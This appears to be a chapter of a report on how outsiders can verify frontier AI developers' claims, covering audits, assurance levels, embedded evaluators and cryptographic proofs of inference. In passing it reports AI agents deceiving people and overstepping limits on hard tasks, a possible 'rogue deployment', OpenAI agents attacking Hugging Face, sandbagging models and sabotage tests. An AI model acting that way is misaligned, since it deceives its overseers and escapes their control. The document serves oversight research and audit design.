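Removing exact copies of the questions from the training data solves only part of the problem. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that a much cruder kind of overlap predicts scores. Its measure asks how well the word frequencies in a body of training data would predict the words in a benchmark. If q(w) is how often a word w appears in the benchmark and p(w) is how often it appears in the training data, the measure is:

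H = −Σ q(w) × log p(w)

H is low when the benchmark's words are common in the training data. In a large set of training experiments, models trained on data with a lower H consistently scored higher. A model should do better on subjects covered in its training, so this isn't cheating. But a reader who doesn't know the training data can't easily tell a generally capable model from one whose training happened to resemble the test.

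Openness and validity therefore conflict. Publishing a test lets outsiders find its faults, as Yu and colleagues did with SWE-bench, but later models may learn the answers. Keeping it private protects the questions, but errors can persist, as they did in FrontierMath for about a year and a half. METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished to stop developers from training on them, as Marcus notes, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about the tasks' quality.

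If benchmark questions are private, someone has to keep them, and people will reasonably ask who pays for them. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath until December 2024, after the benchmark had come out, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the funding. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was verbal. Epoch later arranged to withhold about 50 of the solutions from OpenAI.

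Such a reserve allows a rough check. If OpenAI's models did much better on problems whose solutions the company held, outsiders could suspect that it had used them. But 50 problems can reveal only large differences. Suppose a model solves 60% of 250 problems whose solutions its developer has and 50% of the 50 others. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 250 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.077

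The gap of 10 percentage points is about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. An examiner who could search the training data for the problems would learn much more.

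## What an independent audit adds, and when it deserves trust

An independent audit needs qualified people outside the developer's control, access to the company and its confidential evidence, and a stated standard, so that a second auditor with the same evidence could say whether the company met it. The auditors choose their own questions, or can at least add to the agreed ones. They publish an opinion, which is a conclusion under their own name with the reasons for it and its limits.

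*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the non-profit AVERI, similarly defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's claims, combined with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might do some of this auditing, so they have an interest in the idea's success.

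Few examinations of AI developers have had all of these parts. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in were qualified, saw private evidence and published a report, but they had agreed on their questions with OpenAI and did not judge the company against any standard. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against accounting rules, but a safety auditor may have little to check against besides the company's own policy, and a company can fully comply with a lax policy.

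### Checking what a company did, and what never happened

OpenAI says it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. To check this, an auditor could list the jobs running before the pause, see which stopped, ask who approved any exceptions and interview the engineers separately. She would learn most from discrepancies, such as a job that was listed as stopped in the schedule but kept using chips. Publishing only some of these records would be less convincing, because OpenAI would choose which ones to release and readers could not question the engineers.

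Claims that something never happened are harder to check, even for an auditor. In Anthropic's search for security incidents, the first scan set aside about 472 million of 481 million records as showing no sign of internet access. If an auditor reads 3,000 of those records, chosen at random, and finds no incident, she can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the set-aside records contains one (3/3,000). But one in 1,000 would still be about 472,000 records with incidents. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to show that something never happened, although it works well for estimating how common something is.

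An auditor can check some absence claims through compute accounting, which means tracking what a company's chips were doing. Suppose a developer's chips can supply 100 million hours of computing in a quarter, and its declared work used 96 million. Undeclared work used at most 4 million hours, so a secret training run that needed 10 million cannot have happened on those chips. The argument fails if the developer has chips the auditor doesn't know about, or if it recorded the secret run as customer traffic. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this accounting technically challenging and predicts that less thorough audits will have to take claims about computing power on trust.

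Compute accounting would also miss an incident like the January one that Anthropic overlooked, because it happened during an ordinary test run. An auditor might hear about such an incident only from an employee who remembers it. The paper therefore recommends protected channels for whistleblowers and a right for auditors to interview staff.

### Four levels of assurance

Since audits vary so much in depth, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence each deserves.

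| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with and without filters; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, samples of logs and training data, decision records, interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
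| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records, checks on the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

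An auditor at AAL-1 might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she might report that she had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, she could state that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size.

Brundage and his co-authors estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had achieved, and AAL-2 possible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

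At both lower levels, the auditor assumes the company isn't actively deceiving her. The audits feasible now therefore protect readers much better against a careless company than against a dishonest one.

### What METR learned inside the companies

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the aim was to find out whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR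 expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and incidents that the companies had reported privately to METR. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

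Outsiders could not have reached these conclusions from published material, because some of the models were unreleased and many design details were secret. For example, METR learned that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. But it cites the companies' own statements for the claim that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look readable.

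Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so they weren't a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but hundreds of them had cooperated in ways nobody at the company had authorized. The episode makes METR's warning look well judged. However, METR wrote the *Progress Report* for its supporters, and METR itself describes the risk report there as the most rigorous independent assessment to date.

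METR has also reviewed documents in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and has continued to share private material since. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might, on its own initiative, contribute to a later catastrophe.

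Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version. METR read them and thought that Anthropic could have released part of one, but that publishing the rest would have harmed Anthropic without helping the public understand the risk much better. Anthropic had justified four of the cuts as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four passages contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. Readers of the public version could see where the cuts were but couldn't judge the reasons for them.

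METR learned more from Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions than from reading the redacted passages. It learned from one answer that an automated scan of Anthropic's training tasks, which looked for incentives to seek power, had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had done a basic check of those tasks by hand, and METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could complete a hidden side task, and said the model had probably done worse than reported. That made the result less alarming, but the flaws made METR somewhat more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

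The other 2026 review covers the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests for this risk that they were no longer informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them, roughly, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

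METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why Anthropic's statement about its employee survey meant so little. The lowest answer that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which would be alarming, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have made the same statement. Five employees had given other answers. Anthropic contacted them, and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. The system card had already disclosed the number of such employees, but METR learned about the missing answer only from its private correspondence with Anthropic.

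METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low. Some of Anthropic's private material was reassuring, but METR also needed evidence from outside the company, namely its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research during months of public use. In this case, private access mostly helped METR find weaknesses in Anthropic's argument, and much of the support for the conclusion came from the model's public use.

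METR (2026) published its original review next to a version that anticipates Anthropic's corrections, and recommends reading the original. The mistake therefore stays on record even after Anthropic fixes it. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It didn't use that right or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions only. The review took about two months, from March 6 to May 8, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for about three months when it was published.

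### Random auditors in Gujarat

Both 2026 reviews agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. A reader may wonder whether an evaluator that depends on a company for access would have felt free to disagree. The best evidence on how an auditor's incentives affect audit results comes from factories in western India.

The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described an experiment that changed this. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years, while the others kept the old one.

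Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report that a factory was within the limits when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one.

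The factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which could face severe penalties from the regulator if auditors truthfully reported extreme pollution. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

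AI auditing lacks two conditions that helped in Gujarat. The law there required factories to admit an auditor, so an honest one didn't risk losing access to the whole industry. A technician with the right equipment could also repeat a measurement at the same chimney and expect a similar result. But two competent AI evaluators may disagree about whether a model's behavior was deceptive, in which case a recheck can't easily distinguish a dishonest auditor from one who made a different but reasonable judgment.

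### How AI evaluators are chosen and paid

AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as the Gujarati factories did, but don't always pay them. METR is funded by donations. CNBC (2026) reported in October that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, and had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Other evaluators are businesses. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work, had grown from eight employees to about thirty in a year and raised $40 million from investors.

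Funding an auditor through donations removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the auditor still needs access from the company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in the CNBC report whether an auditor's business would dry up after an unfavorable report. METR doesn't bill the companies it examines, but its investigators acknowledged after the Hugging Face inquiry that it has the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly argues that forbidding payment that depends on the result isn't enough if a paid auditor still hopes for future work.

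*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something closer to the Gujarat reform. Leading AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The paper also lists conflicts of interest that a central fund would not remove by itself. An assessor may own shares in a developer because she used to work there, or may hope to work there next. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period and to have a protected way to report interference.

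They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to the fund, or about $10 million to $50 million for the top companies. Even $10 million would probably cover the several million dollars a year that Brundage and his co-authors expect an AAL-3 audit to cost. Finding auditors would be harder than paying them. So few organizations are qualified that a random draw might often pick the one the company would have chosen anyway. Companies could also stop paying into a voluntary fund if they disliked its reports.

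Koivula and Tlaie cite Germany's TÜV as a precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect boilers. It grew into a system that now certifies cars and medical devices. The boiler owners had a strong reason to want honest inspections, since their own property could blow up. An AI developer bears only part of the loss if its model harms other people.

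### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it calls embedded assessors. It said the assessors would get access to internal resources such as unfinished models, source code, training data and technical documents, and could talk to some of the people who do the work, depending on the assessment.

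| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the selected run |
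| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim is that something did not happen, and Apollo could not test that at all from published material.

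UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, explains that Apollo can examine only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, but has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavorable. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects those conclusions.

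*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of an unusual rule on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer says the company skipped a test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

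The rule prevents Apollo from publishing office gossip as fact, and readers could learn something from a refusal. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI would refuse to attest to half of all embarrassing facts but only a tenth of harmless ones. A reader who initially thought a fact equally likely to be embarrassing or harmless would, after a refusal, put the chance that it was embarrassing at 83% (0.5/0.6). Each refusal is less informative if the company often refuses for legitimate reasons. Readers also need to know roughly what the refusal concerned, which Apollo may not be able to explain without revealing the fact itself.

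OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else contacts the assessors, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule would discourage the employees an auditor most needs to hear from, those who think the company is hiding something.

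METR's agreement gives it the most freedom in how it studies its subject, but OpenAI has narrowed that subject to a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI. In its proposal, METR wrote that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

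Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. That refusal is some evidence of independence.

### The September promise and the November terms

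The critics and OpenAI mainly disagree about whether these terms keep Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, responded to such criticism by saying that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for assessing safety claims. Both can be right, because a company can give assessors deep access to a few systems and none to the rest.

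Von Arx also complained that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. This partly addresses the complaint about interviews but not the one about messages, where an auditor might find doubts that nobody would raise in an arranged meeting.

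Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired the month before, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI's spokesperson said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord of September, which are weaker than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and thinks it may well have kept its White House commitments, but he argues that it has not kept Altman's promise.

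The critics are right about the wording, because no ordinary employee needs to notify management before a colleague can talk to her about work. But an outside group with a defined task could still produce a better audit than one with unrestricted access and no clear question. Apollo has at least four claims to test, and if its reports show that OpenAI's restrictions prevented it from testing one of them, readers will know which claim to doubt. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without a good reason.

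### The October dismissals

In October, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information." Two of them, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to outside assessment.

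Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need evidence of what the employees disclosed, to whom and with what permission. OpenAI has that evidence, and none of the four assessors has announced plans to examine it.

The dismissals could damage later audits even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what her colleagues did wrong can't tell how much is safe to say to an assessor. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

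### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators before OpenAI did. Its first evaluators come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, whereas OpenAI's assessors are mostly specialists in the relevant research. According to CNBC, the Faculty evaluators will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. They are due to get broader access than OpenAI's assessors, but Anthropic itself pays for the work and already has business ties with Accenture.

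Anthropic admits there is no settled way to fund evaluators or decide what they should see. It says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In October, it was discussing pilots of "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profits, which would pay for their own part in the pilots.

Anthropic's record of inviting outside review is uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not. There was a good case for requesting one, because METR had found a miscounted answer in the February report.

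### Whether an audit only moves the trust

A skeptic can object that an audit just replaces trust in a company with trust in an auditor. Most people can't check METR's reasoning about Opus 4.6 any better than they can check Anthropic's.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, took this objection further in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, audits spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors could not examine all the work these institutions did, so they often examined the systems for controlling it instead. Institutions learned to produce the records that auditors wanted, and the audits reassured the public without informing it. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, the usual response was to demand more auditing.

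AI audits could easily fail in the same way. An auditor might confirm that a developer has a safety policy, that a committee met and that somebody completed every item on the release checklist, without asking whether the tests on the list could detect a dangerous model. Even the sample conclusion for AAL-2, that the company followed its release procedure, would be worth little if the procedure was bad. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself warns against letting audits become a "checkbox exercise".

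An audit can assess how strong a company's evidence is, not just confirm that the company collected it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's employee survey, it examined what the answers could establish and found that they established very little.

Some auditors deserve more trust than others, which the charge that trust has merely moved also overlooks. The value of a favorable report depends on how much more likely it is when the claim is true than when it is false, the same ratio that measures the value of a second expert's agreement. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors passed at least 88% of the factories that exceeded the particulate limit (52/59). Even if they also passed every clean factory, a pass was only about 1.1 times as likely for a clean factory as for a dirty one, so it was nearly worthless as evidence. People still had to trust an auditor under the new system, but if it cut those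 false passes by 80%, the ratio would rise to as much as 5.7.

Outsiders can also test an auditor in ways they can't test a developer. Before anyone relies on an auditor, an exercise like the hidden-objective game could show what share of planted problems she detects. It wouldn't show whether she is willing to publish bad news about a company she depends on.

For an audit to deserve trust, somebody has to check the auditors. Brundage and his co-authors propose a supervisory body modeled on the one the US Congress created to oversee company auditors after Enron collapsed. The body could catch false reports without repeating every audit, though Power might see it as one more layer of ritual. If it redid one in five audits, chosen at random, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have only an 11% chance of escaping a recheck (0.8¹⁰). Random rechecks work much better for factories than for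 AI developers, because there are so few frontier companies that an auditor might complete only two audits a year. If she falsified both, she would have a 64% chance of escaping.

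## Ways to combine release with audit

An official body could recheck only a few audits of frontier developers, but anyone can recheck the part of an audit whose evidence is public. Several arrangements fall between publishing everything and publishing only a verdict, and each helps with some of the five conditions that release must meet to replace an audit.

| Arrangement | Conditions it helps to meet | Main weakness |
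|---|---|---|
| Published audit evidence | Completeness, competence, effort, uptake | Readers must trust the auditor about the removed parts |
| Controlled access for researchers | Competence, and effort if someone funds them | The host controls what they can reach |
| Hash commitment | Authenticity | Useless if the file was false from the start |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Authenticity | Expensive, and limited to short texts |
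| Trusted hardware | Authenticity | Depends on the chip's security |
| Disclosure law | Part of completeness | Companies can leave a lot out |
| Audit law | Effort | The company may choose its auditor |

### Published audit evidence

An auditor can publish her methods, a sample of the evidence and her conclusions while the rest stays confidential. The methods should include her search terms and the instructions she gave to any AI readers, because these show what she could have missed. The sample should be random, because readers would learn almost nothing about the rest of the evidence if the developer picked it. Suppose she classifies 1,300 transcripts as harmless or harmful, then publishes a random 50 with her classifications. If readers find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that she got fewer than about 6% of the 1,300 wrong (3/50).

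The developer will usually want to remove some text. The auditor has read that text, so she can add a signed redaction statement giving her judgment of whether the removals affect her conclusions. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack opened with one.

Such a statement can help a reader who will never see the missing passages. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that they undermine the conclusion. She expects an auditor to declare the removals unimportant in 95% of cases where they really are and, through error or pressure, in 10% of cases where they aren't. After reading the statement, she should put the chance that the passages undermine the conclusion at:

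0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 3%

If she thinks the auditor would sign a false statement half the time, the chance that the statement is false falls only to about 12%. A statement from an auditor who depends on the developer's goodwill is therefore weak evidence.

An auditor's statement about a company's redactions would be more useful if the auditor had to choose among fixed wordings, such as "the redactions don't matter," "the redactions remove some of the support for the conclusion, but it still holds," or "readers can't assess the conclusion without the redacted material." If the statement is optional, an auditor can omit it when it would embarrass the company. The company also shouldn't be able to redact the statement.

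*OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before its assessors publish. A delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could use. But the published report should describe the model as the auditor found it, or readers will credit the developer's own tests with catching the flaw.

### Access without the weights

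Outside researchers can also experiment on a model without receiving a copy. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, already offers this for open models too large for most universities to run. A researcher writes a short program specifying which activations to read or change, and the service runs it on its own computers and returns only the results she asked to save. A developer could offer the same service for a closed model and let researchers retrain temporary copies. Investigators in the auditing game exposed one of the sandbagging models by retraining it.

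The results can leak parts of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using only the public interface. A host can reduce this risk by limiting how much data leaves its servers. At one gigabyte a day, copying even the 1.4-terabyte compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take almost four years.

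Controlled access brings in specialists whom an auditor might not employ. They can pursue their own questions, but only about the model, since they don't see the company's records or talk to its staff. They also have to trust the host about which model is running. If the developer decides who gets access, it can exclude its critics.

### A hash commitment, step by step

A commitment lets a developer lock in its model file before a test without showing the file to anyone. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) says a commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the file, and binding, so that nobody can later pass off a different file as the original.

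A hash function such as SHA-256 can provide both. It turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, which for a file containing only "abc" begins with ba7816bf. Suppose an evaluator wants to test Astra on private questions and prove later that nobody swapped the questions or the model:

1. OpenAI picks a long random number r, computes c = H(r, W), where H is the hash function and W is the file of weights, and publishes c.
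2. The evaluator picks her own random number s, computes d = H(s, T), where T contains the questions and the scoring rule, and publishes d.
3. They run the test and publish the score.
4. When the evaluator retires the questions, she publishes s and T. Anyone can compute H(s, T) and compare it with d.
5. OpenAI shows r and W to an auditor, who computes H(r, W) and compares it with c. The public never sees the weights.

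The random numbers protect files whose contents are easy to guess. If someone committed to a percentage score with one decimal place and left out the random number, anybody could hash all 1,001 possible scores and see which one matched.

The order of the steps also matters, because a developer that sees the audit data before committing to a model could train the model to pass. The certification process that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* illustrates allows this. Here OpenAI commits first, but it could still cheat by committing to ten versions of Astra and later acknowledging only the one that scored best, unless someone keeps a public list of every commitment. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments and scores on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Its pilot study also found that AI judges changed some of their scores once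 they were no longer blind, which is a reason to finish the scoring before revealing anything.

A developer can commit to a whole log in the same way. It hashes each transcript, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it publishes. If the log has 1,300 transcripts, the developer can later prove that any one was included by revealing about 11 other hashes. Readers can then ask for a random sample. If the developer has altered 5% of the files since publishing the hash, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one altered file (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). But no sample will include a run that the developer left out of the log.

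### Zero-knowledge proofs

In the fifth step, somebody still has to see the weights. Even with the weights, the auditor would have to rerun the test to know that this model produced the score. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how a developer could prove the score while keeping the weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the reader that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In this case, the statement is roughly:

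The developer knows r and W such that H(r, W) = c and the model W scores x on test T.

To produce the proof, the developer writes the model's entire calculation as equations and commits to every intermediate value. The reader's computer then checks random combinations of the equations instead of redoing the calculation. Most of a language model's calculation is matrix multiplication, which takes much less work to check than to redo. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Recomputing A × B in the ordinary way takes about a trillion multiplications. The reader can instead pick a random column x of zeros and ones and check whether A(Bx) = Cx, which takes about 300 million. If C is wrong, the check exposes the error at least half the time, and 40 repetitions leave less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing it. Practical systems use more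 efficient checks and disguise the values so that the checks don't reveal them.

Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an earlier system, zkLLM, took more than six minutes to prove a single inference on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

Anthropic published FlashProve on November 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes it as a prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic compared FlashProve with an older system, VerInf, which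 took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes another new system, which proves a model's complete reply.

| System | Largest model tested | Cost of proving | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as measured on Llama 2 | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
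| FlashProve | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times the usual GPU cost | 19 MB per 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | 135 MiB per 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |

(The first row covers only that measurement. Solberg notes that zkLLM can prove models of up to 13 billion parameters.)

A short test is now affordable. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so a test of 1,000 such requests would cost about $64. With FlashProve, proving 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU.

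However, Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the developer of a closed model could run only about nineteen such tests before exposing them. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

Developers can't yet prove long agent runs, which matter most for safety. FlashProve handles up to 1,024 tokens, and the longest sequence Solberg reports for Sable is 16,384 tokens. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and part of the work of proving a text grows with the square of its length.

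Most systems also prove something slightly different from what a company serves. Commercial models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of simultaneous users. FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the top choices of FlashProve's version at every token.

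This matters less for a benchmark score than for an exact reply. On two Qwen3 models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. But a small average difference could hide a change in rare behavior, such as an attack that occurs once in 10,000 runs. A developer could avoid the problem by serving the whole-number version to its customers. Solberg's version generated text at 79% to 109% of the speed of a common compressed format, but it was slower to process long prompts.

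*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove what the company serves. The system leaves the ordinary model running, records its calculations and checks a random sample of them, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, it accepts a reply even if just under half of the computation is wrong. A provider that cheated on half would pass 105 random checks with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so it would almost certainly fail even if it retried 2⁶⁴ times. Catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of the work takes 691 checks in each group instead of 105. Song has generated full proofs only for small models, so this approach is further from practical use.

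### Trusted hardware

A cheaper option is to trust a chip. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip contains a secret key, with which it signs a record of the software it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to let a developer and an auditor run a test without showing each other their secrets:

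1. The sealed environment starts from publicly known software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that the key belongs to that software.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and test code.
3. The environment runs the test and signs a record linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score.
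4. The record goes into a public log. Later, users can query the model in another sealed environment and receive signed evidence that each answer came from the model with that score.

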